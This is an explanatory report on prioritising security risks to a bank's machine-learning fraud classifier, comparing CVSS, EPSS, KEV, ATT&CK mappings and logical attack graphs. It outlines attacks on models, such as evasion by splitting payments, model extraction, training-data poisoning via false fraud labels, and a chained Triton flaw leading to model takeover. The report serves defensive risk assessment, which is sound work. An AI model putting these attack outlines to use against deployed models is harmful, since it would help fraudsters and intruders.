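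For now, a buyer of AI products will find CVEs for cases like EchoLeak but few for a model that is simply easy to fool. If the bank replaced its own classifier with a vendor's, it would have to ask the vendor how often evasion attacks succeed and how many queries it takes to copy the model, because a CVE record is unlikely to include either figure.

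## Ranking risks by severity and likelihood

The bank's team has ATT&CK techniques and a CVSS score for each of its five findings. Sorting by score would put the registry flaw first at 9.8 and poisoning last at 5.3, but would ignore how likely each attack is. The team also needs a way to score a technique that involves several flaws at once. Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues point out in *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) that there is no standard method for combining CVSS scores, so the team has to choose one and understand its assumptions.

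### Scoring a technique from its flaws

Suppose an intruder on the bank's network could use T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services, against four servers. One has the registry flaw, and the other three each have a minor flaw that scores 4.0.

| Method | Result for T1210 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 9.8 | The attacker finds the worst flaw, and the others add nothing |
| Average score | 5.5 | The attacker is equally likely to use any of the four |
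| Count of flaws | 4 | All flaws are equally bad |
| Severity × likelihood | 9.8 × 0.05 = 0.49 for the registry flaw, if its likelihood is 0.05 | Somebody knows the likelihood, and multiplying a CVSS score makes sense |

The highest score is a reasonable choice if the attacker can reach every server, though T1210 would get 9.8 whether the bank had one critical flaw or twenty. With an average, fixing one of the minor flaws would raise the score from 5.5 to 5.9, even though the network would be safer.

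Longueira-Romero and colleagues describe two biases that arise when scores are combined with simple arithmetic. Taking the maximum can make a whole system look critical because of one flaw that nobody can exploit. Accumulating scores can produce a critical score from many minor flaws. For instance, suppose each score is treated as a probability out of 10, and the combined score is the chance that at least one of the events happens. Ten flaws that score 3.0 would then combine to 9.7.

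Their remedy is to reduce each score first, according to whether the flaw affects a function in use, whether an attacker can reach it, how deep in the system it lies and whether exploit code exists. They tested this on OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller with five known flaws, and the filtering removed two of them. The approach is sensible, and the bank could apply it using its inventory.

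However, the last step of their formula is wrong. The three remaining flaws have a combined score of 7.8. The formula divides this by the average original score of 8.6 and subtracts the quotient from 10, giving 9.1. Because of the subtraction, worse flaws produce a lower result, and a system with no exploitable flaws would score 10.

Rankings can also combine counts with averages. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) examines a formula that ranks types of weakness by multiplying a frequency score, based on how many CVEs each type has, by a severity score, based on their average CVSS score. The formula rescales the averages using the lowest and highest scores of individual CVEs. Because averages vary less than individual scores, the severity scores ranged only from 0.28 to 0.97 instead of from 0 to 1, which weakened the influence of severity on the ranking.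 The paper's replacement formula uses the lowest and highest averages instead, and takes the logarithm of the count twice, which reduces the advantage of very common types.

### Why multiplying CVSS scores is disputed

Multiplying a CVSS score by a likelihood treats an 8 as twice as bad as a 4, which the scale doesn't support. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) explains the problem with the five-point ratings that many companies use, in which a "minor" impact counts as 2 and a "possible" attack as 3. These numbers only record an order, so the letters A to E would work just as well, and multiplying B by C has no defined meaning.

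CVSS scores are less crude than that, because a formula calculates them from weighted metrics. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on scoring attacks that reverse-engineer hardware, notes that the version 3 formula can be read as a calculation with probabilities. That reading would make multiplication easier to justify, but the weights don't come from measured frequencies, so the 0.85 for a network attack doesn't mean that 85% of such attacks succeed. Wunder and colleagues' *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites critics who find the formula not "empirically or theoretically justified".

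Multiplying severity by likelihood is acceptable for roughly sorting risks if the order would stay the same on a different scale. The product is a poor basis for saying that one risk is three times as large as another.

### A published model that uses ATT&CK and CVSS

Yun and Min (2025), in *MITRE ATT&CK-Driven Threat Analysis for Edge-IoT Environment*, built a complete ranking for networks of edge devices, the small computers that process data close to sensors and machines. They matched each of the 14 attack types in Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of normal and malicious activity recorded on a testbed, to the closest ATT&CK techniques. For each type, they then searched the previous four years of CVEs for related flaws and kept the one with the highest CVSS 3.1 base score.

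Yun and Min included three more measures in the model. For detection, they trained a neural network to recognise the attacks in noisy data and recorded its recall, the share of each type that it caught. For difficulty, they counted how many of the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's outline of an intrusion, each attack involves. For frequency, they counted the records of each attack in the dataset.

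```
Risk = 0.35 × Impact + 0.30 × Frequency + 0.25 × Detection + 0.10 × Difficulty

Impact     = highest CVSS score / 10
Frequency  = share of attack records, on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1
Detection  = 1 − recall
Difficulty = 0.1 + 0.9 × (stages / 7)^1.5
```

The model is partly based on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which multiplies the frequency of losses by their size. Yun and Min add instead, so that a rare but severe attack keeps a high score. The drawback is that an attack nobody carries out would still get 0.34 for impact if its worst CVE scored 9.8.

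SQL injection ranked first by a wide margin, largely because the neural network detected fewer than 20% of cases. That low detection rate alone adds more than 0.20 to the score. Malicious file uploads also ranked near the top and were hard to detect. Ransomware ranked fourth because easy detection partly offset its high impact and difficulty. Attacks that flood a network with traffic were frequent, but their lower CVSS scores left them in the middle of the ranking or below.

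To test the ranking, Yun and Min raised and lowered each weight by 5 and 10 percentage points and compared the new order with the old one. They used two rank correlations, which equal 1 when two orders are identical. Spearman's coefficient depends on how far items move, and Kendall's on how many pairs swap places. Their thresholds for a robust model were 0.9 for Spearman's and 0.8 for Kendall's. They found the ranking highly stable under every change except lowering the weight of difficulty by 10 points, which removed difficulty from the model.

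High correlations mean that the exact weights matter little, but they can't show that the ranking is right, because both orders come from the same model and data. For example, if Yun and Min's neural network is unusually bad at spotting SQL injection, that attack will stay near the top under almost any weights.

Rating a technique by its highest CVE score also inflates severity, especially for techniques with many known flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores of 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025, and about one in ten scored 9.8 or more. If an analyst linked 30 of those CVEs to a technique at random, the chance that at least one scored 9.8 or more would be about 96%. That one score would make the technique critical even if nobody on the network used the affected product.

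Frequency is the weakest part of the model. The number of records in a testbed dataset depends on which attacks the researchers chose to run, for how long, and how much traffic each produces. One flooding attack can generate thousands of records, while a successful password theft may generate a handful. The dataset's timestamps were too inconsistent to use, so Yun and Min couldn't convert records into attacks per month. They acknowledge that they relied on a single dataset and recommend using data from the site being assessed.

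The difficulty term is also odd because it assigns a higher risk to attacks that need more stages. Yun and Min argue that such attacks involve more of the system and are harder to defend against, but every extra stage is another chance for the attacker to fail. The term also conflicts with the model's CVSS term, which is higher for flaws that are easier to exploit.

No published study seems to combine ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques, CVSS scores and likelihoods in one ranking for a machine-learning pipeline. The closest is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which covers systems built on language models. It uses the CVSS exploitability sub-score for the steps of an attack and adds impact only at the attacker's goal, but exploitability measures how easy a step is, not how often anyone attempts it.

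### Where likelihoods come from

For flaws with a CVE, the usual source of likelihood estimates is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes for free. EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days and updates the figure daily. Its machine-learning model uses evidence such as the flaw's age, vendor, CVSS metrics, online discussion and public exploit code. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores all published CVEs, of which there are more than 318,000, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that develops the model. On a test where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1, version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4.

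A bank that plans by the year has to convert the 30-day figure. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, use this formula:

```
P(one year) = 1 − (1 − P(30 days))^(365/30)
```

An EPSS score of 0.01 converts to a probability of about 0.115 over a year. The formula assumes that the score stays constant, which Hellsten and colleagues themselves call naive. EPSS scores can change greatly once exploit code appears.

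EPSS also predicts exploitation anywhere in the world, not at this bank specifically. A flaw in a popular website tool may have a high score even if the bank's copy sits behind a firewall. Specialist software can have a low score even when the risk to the bank is high. Hellsten and colleagues found very low scores for devices in power substations, which ordinary criminals have little reason to attack. The same could be true of a little-used model registry, even if one determined gang wanted to get into it.

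CERT/CC has criticised the process behind the EPSS model as opaque, even to members of the FIRST group that supports it. *FORGE* (2026) points out that the model gives weight to the existence of exploit code without checking that the code works.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) provides firmer evidence because it lists flaws that attackers have already used. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes FIRST's own advice that evidence of exploitation should override an EPSS score. But attackers may also have exploited flaws that KEV doesn't list, and the date of an entry is when CISA listed the flaw, not when attackers first used it.

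Threat reports coded by ATT&CK technique are a third source, and they can cover behaviour that involves no software flaw. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng et al., 2025) describes a study by Oosthoek and Doerr that mapped 951 Windows malware families to techniques. Counting the families that use each technique shows what malware can do, but it gives every family equal weight, however many computers it infected.

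Evidence about a particular attacker can be more useful than a general count. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Targeted Risk Prioritization to Improve Network Cyber Defense* (2023) describes a model trained on flaws that particular attackers had exploited. To cover 80% of the flaws associated with the hacking group APT28, a defender would have to fix the top 6.5% of the model's list, compared with the top 34.3% of a list sorted by CVSS score. The laboratory was testing its own model, and the test involved only 12 flaws, but the principle suits the bank because its main opponents are card fraudsters.

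### How well CVSS and EPSS predict exploitation

Martinuz and Ceravolo compared the two systems by asking what a team would catch if it could examine only 5% of new CVEs. They ranked the CVEs by the scores available 30 days after publication, then checked which ones CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days.

| CVEs published | Later added to KEV | In the top 5% by CVSS | In the top 5% by EPSS |
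|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40, so CVSS did better than chance, and EPSS did much better than CVSS. The second group is too small to show which score did better. In both groups, more than half of the flaws that attackers later exploited were on neither list.

CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on the CVSS list scored exactly 9.8, and the researchers had to choose them by publication date from 3,743 with that score. Even the best possible choice would have caught only nine of the 40. A bank that sorts its scanner results by CVSS could easily find its registry flaw tied with many others.

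Empirical Security found a larger advantage for EPSS when it compared both systems with its own records of attacks. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that a policy of fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more would select 50.7% of CVEs and cover 74.6% of those exploited in the next 30 days. EPSS could achieve about the same coverage by selecting only 6% of CVEs. The company has an interest in the result, but EPSS also did better in Martinuz and Ceravolo's larger group.

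*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is much less favourable to EPSS. Fewer than 20% of the KEV flaws it studied had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them. That threshold is demanding, though, because very few flaws reach it. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CVE-2025-68613, scored only 0.035 a week after publication, which still put it in the top 5%. Its score reached 0.638 by day 30, and CISA listed it about two months later.

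A flaw's EPSS score matters for how it ranks against other flaws, so a low score alone is not a reason to ignore it. A team can also combine EPSS and CVSS without multiplying them, by applying them as a sequence of checks, as Shimizu and Hashimoto's *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) proposes. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a test of such a sequence on 28,377 flaws. The test first selected flaws that were in KEV or above an EPSS threshold, then applied a CVSS threshold. With the EPSS threshold at 0.088, the true-positive rate was 48.89%, so a short urgent list can still miss about half of the exploited flaws.

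Another alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. Analysts using CISA's version answer four questions about a flaw: whether attackers are exploiting it, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much harm it would do to the organisation and the public. The answers lead to one of four labels, from "Track" to "Act". CISA has already answered the first three questions for the MLflow upload flaw, so the bank would only need to answer the fourth.

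### Less time between disclosure and attack

AI systems that write exploits have made slow reviews of scores more dangerous. In April 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cited an estimate from the Zero Day Clock that the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to confirmed exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. SANS also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws in internal tests, compared with two by the best earlier model.

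The drop from 2.3 years may overstate the change. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, its 2026 figure can include only flaws that attackers exploited within a few months, because the slower cases haven't happened yet. Even before the latest models, exploit code could appear quickly. *SecScore* (2024) cites research in which only about 4% of CVEs had public exploit code within a year, but when code appeared, it was typically within two days.

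Martinuz and Ceravolo's data support the same conclusion without relying on an average. Among CVEs published in the first quarter of 2026, CISA listed 27 as exploited within a week, 6 more by day 30, and 11 more over the next 180 days. About 60% of the listings came in the first week, before a monthly review would have covered the flaws. For the 2025 group, the share was 53%.

For the bank, this means checking KEV and EPSS every day, at least for internet-facing software. The registry's firewall gives the team some extra time, since an attacker with a working exploit still needs a way into the network.

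### Attacks that have no CVE

EPSS and KEV can't provide a likelihood for evasion, extraction or poisoning at the bank, because both work from CVE identifiers and these findings have none. A spreadsheet that treats a missing EPSS score as zero would give all three a risk of zero. Some conventional flaws are missing from the CVE List too. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that had appeared in public, for example in a vendor's advisory, but had no record in the list.

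The team could use a rating method that doesn't need a CVE. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal et al., 2024) applies one from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, to systems built on language models. Analysts rate eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four are the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four are how easy the weakness is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how widely attackers know about it, and how likely the defender is to notice an attack.

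These questions work for a fraud classifier. Card thieves have a strong motive and many opportunities, while few merchants would have the skill to extract a model. But the method averages the ratings, which is also arithmetic on an ordered scale. A likelihood rating of 6 out of 9 isn't a probability of 67%.

The bank's own records are better evidence. Investigators can count how many disputed payments followed the splitting pattern and check API logs for any merchant that has sent thousands of oddly similar queries. Success rates from research papers can help where the bank has no cases, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts an attack.

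### Ranking the bank's five findings

The likelihoods in the next table are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that someone successfully carries out the attack on the bank within a year.

| Finding | Likelihood (illustrative) | Base score | Base score × likelihood | Impact sub-score | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.60 | 6.5 | 3.90 | 3.6 | 2.16 |
| Model extraction | 0.30 | 6.5 | 1.95 | 3.6 | 1.08 |
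| Training-data poisoning | 0.20 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 0.10 | 7.8 | 0.78 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| Registry flaw | 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.49 | 5.9 | 0.29 |

Multiplying by likelihood moves the registry flaw from first place to last. However, CVSS base scores already include ease of exploitation, so multiplying them by likelihood counts it twice. For example, an attack that needs no login gets a higher base score and is also more likely. Using an EPSS score as the likelihood wouldn't fix the double counting, since EPSS takes CVSS metrics as inputs.

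The last column avoids the double count by using only the impact sub-score. The order stays the same because it is determined by the likelihoods, which are the numbers the team knows least about. The likelihoods vary twelvefold, while impact varies only from 3.6 to 5.9, and sorting the findings by likelihood alone would give the same order.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that an attack on the registry would do only about 1.6 times as much harm as evasion, a ratio that CVSS does not support. Evasion is 12 times as likely in this example, so the registry would come first if an attack on it did more than 12 times as much harm. If the splitting trick cost the bank £50,000, that threshold would be £600,000, and an intruder who replaced the fraud model could plausibly cause a larger loss. The team should estimate losses in money for at least the top and bottom findings, because sums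 of money can be multiplied by probabilities.

New evidence about the registry flaw could also change the order. With impact measured by the sub-scores, the flaw would rank above unsafe loading if the flaw's likelihood rose above 10%, above poisoning at about 12%, above extraction at about 18% and above evasion at about 37%. The team should revise its likelihood estimate at once if CISA lists the flaw in KEV, and should also consider that an intruder could use the flaw and unsafe loading together.

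The team can patch the registry this week, even though it ranks last, because installing the patch may take only an afternoon. It can still spend most of its time on evasion, since reducing that risk could take months of work on the classifier and would never eliminate it.

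## Estimating risk along a chain of attack steps

The bank's ranking treated the registry flaw and unsafe loading as separate risks, although one intruder could use both. Attacks on the model can also depend on ordinary intrusions. For example, an outsider needs write access to poison the stored payment records, and a database flaw could provide it. The CVSS score for the database flaw covers harm to the database, while the score for poisoning assumes the attacker already has write access. Neither score covers an outsider who exploits the flaw and then poisons the data.

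### Chained flaws with moderate scores

Attackers have chained two flaws in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, which organisations use to manage employees' phones. According to CERT-EU's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in Ivanti EPMM* (2025), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, the first flaw (CVE-2025-4427) has a CVSS score of 5.3 and lets an attacker reach protected resources without valid credentials. The second (CVE-2025-4428) scores 7.2 and lets an attacker run code on the server. Together they let an attacker run code without logging in.

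CISA's *Malicious Listener for Ivanti Endpoint Mobile Management Systems* describes an intrusion that used the pair. The attackers got in around 15 May 2025, two days after Ivanti released a patch, then mapped the network and took credentials from the organisation's user directory.

Scoring flaws separately with CVSS can understate the risk of chaining them. In version 3.1, a network attack with three High impacts scores 7.2 if the attacker needs High privileges and 9.8 if the attacker needs none. A bank that urgently patched only "critical" flaws would have left both Ivanti flaws for later. The security company watchTowr argued that the two could count as a single, more severe flaw, so the scores also depend on how a vendor divides a problem into separate flaws.

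Chained flaws can also give an attacker control of a model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Triton, a server that runs trained models. SecurityWeek reports that two are rated high and one medium. The attack starts with an oversized request, which produces an error message containing the name of a private area of the server's memory. Triton lets users share memory with it by name, but it didn't check that the named memory belonged to the user. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name, then read and change the server's private data.

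Wiz found ways to go from there to full control but withheld the details. An attacker with that control could steal the models or alter their answers. At the bank, the attacker could copy the fraud classifier without sending tens of thousands of queries, or approve a stolen card without fooling the classifier.

In a 2026 commentary for SC Media, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust suggests recording what an attacker needs before exploiting a flaw (its "entry state") and what the attacker has afterwards (its "exit state"). Two flaws form a chain when the exit state of one satisfies the entry state of the other. Greene's examples include two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists their scores as 8.8 and 9.4, so a team that sorted by score would have noticed both anyway. Looking for chains helps most when the individual scores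 are moderate.

### How a logical attack graph works

An attack graph shows the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires. In a logical attack graph, software derives those steps from facts about the network and rules about how attacks work. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a widely used open-source tool that does this with facts from vulnerability scanners, firewall settings and lists of user accounts.

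Two simplified rules for the bank, in the style of MulVAL's language, could look like this:

```
canOverwrite(Attacker, Server) :-
    hasFlaw(Server, missingLogin),
    canConnect(Attacker, Server).

runsCode(Attacker, Machine) :-
    loadsUnsafely(Machine, Server),
    canOverwrite(Attacker, Server).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capitalized words stand for any person or machine. Under the first rule, an attacker can overwrite a server's files if the server has a missing-login flaw and the attacker can connect to it. The conclusion of this rule is a condition of the second. From the facts about the bank's network, the software would derive that an intruder on an office laptop can run code on the serving machine.

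A step requires all its conditions to hold, but several steps may lead to the same result. An intruder could also use a data scientist's password to overwrite the registry's files, and representing that step would require another rule with the same conclusion. A defender can block a step by removing any one of its conditions, but must block every step that leads to a result to prevent it.

*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the output shows which facts and rules led to a compromise, so a team can see which facts to change. The graph also stays manageable on large networks. The number of complete paths can grow exponentially, but *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) states that the number of links between pairs of steps grows only with the square of the network's size.

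The original tool's 24 rules described general methods of attack, so a new CVE usually required only a new fact. However, the tool had no exploit rules for flaws that cause only a loss of confidentiality or integrity, because the vulnerability database didn't record precisely which information an attacker could read or change. This is a serious gap for a bank worried about a stolen or altered model.

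### Adding models and training data to the graph

Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL to cover the assets in their list of pipeline components. A fact about a model identifies its algorithm, its training data and the machines that hold them. A fact about a data job records its input, its output and the machine that runs it. Because large pipelines run on clusters, another rule extends the data and jobs from a cluster's gateway to its worker machines. Facts about monitoring record which machine checks the model's performance and on which machine it can trigger retraining.

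Other rules determine what an attacker can do with these assets. An attacker who can read the model file gains knowledge of the model, and one who can connect to the prediction service may be able to query it.

One of the extension's rules sets ten conditions for evading a model by poisoning it first. A malicious person can get chosen inputs past a model if they know what the model does, have data similar to its training data, can write to both the training data and the labels, and can send the model a few queries. The model must also exist, be open to poisoning, and be vulnerable to examples developed on a stand-in model. The pipeline must keep retraining the model, since poisoned data has no effect on a model that is never trained on it.

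The bank's dishonest merchant could meet many of these conditions without breaking into anything. The merchant writes labels by reporting payments as fraudulent, not by editing a file. The team would therefore have to enter the ability to write labels as a fact or write a rule that derives it from having a merchant account.

### Two paths in a demonstration network

Bitton and colleagues tested the extension on a small, deliberately vulnerable network. A web server and a prediction service face the internet, and a feature store sits behind a second firewall. A training server produces a new model every hour from the data in the feature store. To keep the graph readable, they considered only one goal (evading the model) and two attacks on machine learning.

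The software found two main paths. In the first, the attacker queries the prediction service through a client application and uses only its answers to find an input that evades the model. In the second, the attacker takes over the web server through a known flaw, connects from there to the feature store, and uses SQL injection to poison the training data for the next model.

| Path | Probability of success | Impact | Risk |
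|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evasion | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Poisoning through the web server | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

Steps that exploit no weakness, such as connecting through an open port, are treated as certain to succeed. The impact values come from a scoring system that Bitton and colleagues designed for attacks on models. Poisoning has twice the impact of direct evasion but half the risk, because the attacker has to exploit two conventional flaws first. Bitton and colleagues therefore suggest dealing with direct evasion first.

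That order depends on a value that the paper gives inconsistently. The worked example uses 0.35 for a poisoning attack with low performance, but the paper's formula assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high. The worked example makes more sense, since an attack that performs badly should succeed less often. With the formula as printed, both paths would have a risk of about 0.2, with poisoning very slightly higher.

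### Turning CVSS metrics into probabilities

The values 0.71 and 0.61 for the two conventional flaws come from Access Complexity, the CVSS version 2 metric that became Attack Complexity. Bitton and colleagues sensibly leave out the other exploitability metrics to avoid counting the same obstacle twice, since the graph already represents where the attacker must be and whether they must log in.

However, the numbers are simply the weights from the version 2 formula. Singhal and Ou, whose report NIST published, convert the same metric differently.

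| Access Complexity | Bitton and colleagues | Singhal and Ou |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Three High steps in a row | 0.043 | 0.008 |

The difference between the two conversions grows along a chain. After three difficult steps (last row), one gives a probability about five times as high as the other.

Neither set of numbers comes from counting how often attackers succeed. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), which also uses complexity, calls the original source of its probabilities a "simplistic evaluation" of how easy a flaw is to exploit. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that CVSS doesn't estimate the probability of success, and says researchers use it "in the absence of better indicators". *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) gives a similar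 warning. Converting CVSS scores to probabilities is a convention, and a team that does so should record which version it chose.

For the bank, CVSS 3.1 makes the conversion even cruder because Attack Complexity has only two values. The registry flaw and unsafe loading are both rated Low, so they would get the same probability. The graph would need a separate condition for the data scientist's approval, which made unsafe loading harder to exploit.

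These probabilities also assume that the attacker has met all the earlier conditions and attempts the step. An EPSS score can't directly replace them, because it also depends on whether anyone tries to exploit the vulnerability.

Converted scores are more useful for comparing fixes on one network, where the same convention applies throughout. In one of Singhal and Ou's examples, an attacker can reach a database server through either a web server or employees' workstations, and has a 0.47 probability of taking it over. Patching the web server lowers that only to 0.43, while patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12. A firewall rule that stops the workstations from connecting to the database also lowers it to 0.12, which could help if the patch has to wait.

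### Two paths to approving fraudulent payments

The bank's team can do a similar calculation by hand. Suppose the attacker wants fraudulent payments approved, and the team considers two ways the attacker could change the model to achieve this. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. They cover one year, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Path A: replace the model | Path B: poison the training data |
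|---|---|---|
| First | An intruder gets access to the internal network: 0.1 | A dishonest merchant has an account and tries the attack: 0.5 |
| Second | The intruder exploits the registry flaw: 0.5 | False fraud labels pass the data checks: 0.4 |
| Third | The replaced model passes validation: 0.8 | The retrained model carries the weakness into service: 0.5 |
| Whole path | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

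Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives 0.05 for the registry flaw path and 0.20 for the poisoning path, the same likelihoods used in the ranking of single findings. The probability of the third step accounts for the chance that the bank stops the altered model before it can approve a payment.

Only one of the six steps, exploiting the registry flaw, has a CVSS score. Singhal and Ou's conversion would give that step a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, raising path A's probability to 0.072. The figure from Bitton and colleagues would raise path A's probability to about 0.057. Path B would still be more likely in both cases.

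If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail:

```
1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.136
```

Adding the two probabilities would give 0.14, which is slightly too high because it counts the years in which both attacks succeed twice.

### When both paths go through the same check

The two paths aren't independent, because the bank uses the same tests to validate a replaced model and a retrained one. If those tests include no payments from the gang's merchants, they could miss both a replacement that favours those merchants and a poisoned model that has learned to do the same.

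In this example, the effect on the total is small. If the tests would miss the replaced model whenever they would miss the poisoned one, the chance of at least one success is 0.135 instead of 0.136. Whatever the relationship between the two paths, the total must be between 0.10, the probability of the more likely path, and 0.14, the sum of the two probabilities.

The team's uncertainty about the tests matters more. If they turned out to catch neither kind of altered model, only the first two steps of each path would stand in the attacker's way:

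```
1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.24
```

If the tests caught every altered model, the total would be 0. The figure of 0.136 is therefore an average over very different possibilities, which the team could narrow by running a few deliberately altered models through validation.

Assuming independence can also cause much larger errors when many paths share a check. Suppose ten attacks are certain to reach the same check and each has a 0.5 chance of passing it. The chance that at least one gets through is 0.999 if the outcomes are independent, but only 0.5 if the check either stops all ten or misses all ten. The formula that Bitton and colleagues use for alternative routes multiplies their likelihoods as if they were independent, so it can produce this error. The team can avoid it by calculating the result once assuming the check works and once assuming it fails, then averaging the two, weighted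 by how likely each case is.

### Recalculating after an improvement

The team can use the same figures to compare controls. This table assumes that the paths are independent.

| Change | Path A | Path B | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.136 |
| Patch the registry, so that the exploit always fails | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Improve the data checks, so that false labels pass half as often (0.2) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.088 |
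| Improve validation, so that altered models pass half as often (0.4 and 0.25) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.069 |

Better validation helps most because both attack paths pass through it. Weak validation didn't appear in the ranking of five findings because it isn't a software flaw or an attack. Validation may also be the hardest part to improve. A model that approves everything should fail an ordinary accuracy test, but one that makes an exception for a single merchant could pass.

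The bank should still patch the registry, but the actual risk from path A wouldn't drop to zero, because the intruder could use a stolen password or exploit a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Singhal and Ou list unknown flaws among the main challenges for attack graphs.

### The cost of writing rules and the danger of missing ones

Someone has to write and update MulVAL's rules. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) examined 938 papers and found 38 that added rules, so a team that wants broad coverage has to collect rules from many separate projects. The survey's list makes this easier, but the team would still have to add rules for newer attacks and for its own pipeline.

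Automation may reduce the work of producing rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) proposes extracting them from written reports of attacks, a job that experts have traditionally done by hand. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) starts with rules that AI generates from plain-language descriptions, but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work. For now, a person who knows the pipeline should check any generated rules.

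A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. A wrong rule can add an impossible path, which a reviewer may notice and delete, but a missing rule removes a real path without any warning, and the graph looks just as complete as before. A mismatched name can also remove a real path. The printed examples from Bitton and colleagues call query access `queryAccess3` in one rule and `queryAccess5` in another, and the software treats these as unrelated conditions. The files behind their demonstration presumably use consistent names, but anyone who copies the printed rules would have to correct the names.

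The bank's calculation leaves out evasion, in which a thief splits up a payment to reach the same goal without changing the model. Evasion had an illustrative likelihood of 0.60 in the ranking of single findings. Adding it as a third independent path would raise the total likelihood from 0.136 to about 0.65.

Singhal and Ou assume that attackers keep every privilege they gain. That is reasonable for a stolen administrator account, but a replaced fraud model may last only until the next weekly retraining. The graph shows that the attack is possible but not how long the bank would be exposed, so the team has to record the duration separately.

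To look for missing paths, the team can check that each ATT&CK and ATLAS technique on its list either appears in the graph or has a written reason for its absence. It can also enter the facts from a past fraud case and see whether the rules reproduce what the attacker did.

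## Scoring systems designed for machine learning

Bitton and colleagues built their own severity score for the impact values in their attack graph because CVSS leaves out factors such as an attacker's knowledge of the model. Three later systems are also intended to go beyond CVSS. FRAME ranks attacks on a particular machine-learning system, AIVSS extends CVSS to AI agents, and a draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum grades jailbreaks. Only Bitton and colleagues' 2021 score and FRAME suit the bank's fraud classifier, and the two assess poisoning differently.

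### A severity score from experts' comparisons

Bitton and colleagues score attack techniques, such as evasion by someone who can only query the model. Their score has four parts: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the harm it does, and how often it succeeds. They weighted these parts using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights from many small comparisons.

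In a typical question, an expert judged which of two abilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. Comparing every pair of items would take too long, so AHP arranges them in a hierarchy and compares only items in the same group. The 19 kinds of access and knowledge alone would form 171 pairs. Comparing the 11 kinds of access with each other, then the 8 kinds of knowledge, and then the two groups takes 55 + 28 + 1 = 84 comparisons. The actual hierarchy splits these groups further.

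Suppose an expert thinks that the model file is twice as hard to obtain as the training data, and that the training data is three times as hard to obtain as similar data from elsewhere. The model file should then be six times as hard to obtain as the similar data. If the expert agrees, the weights are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the expert answers "twice" instead of "six times", the answers contradict each other. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and about 1 for random ones. In this example the ratio would be about 0.12. Bitton and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 and asked experts whose ratio exceeded it to revise their answers.

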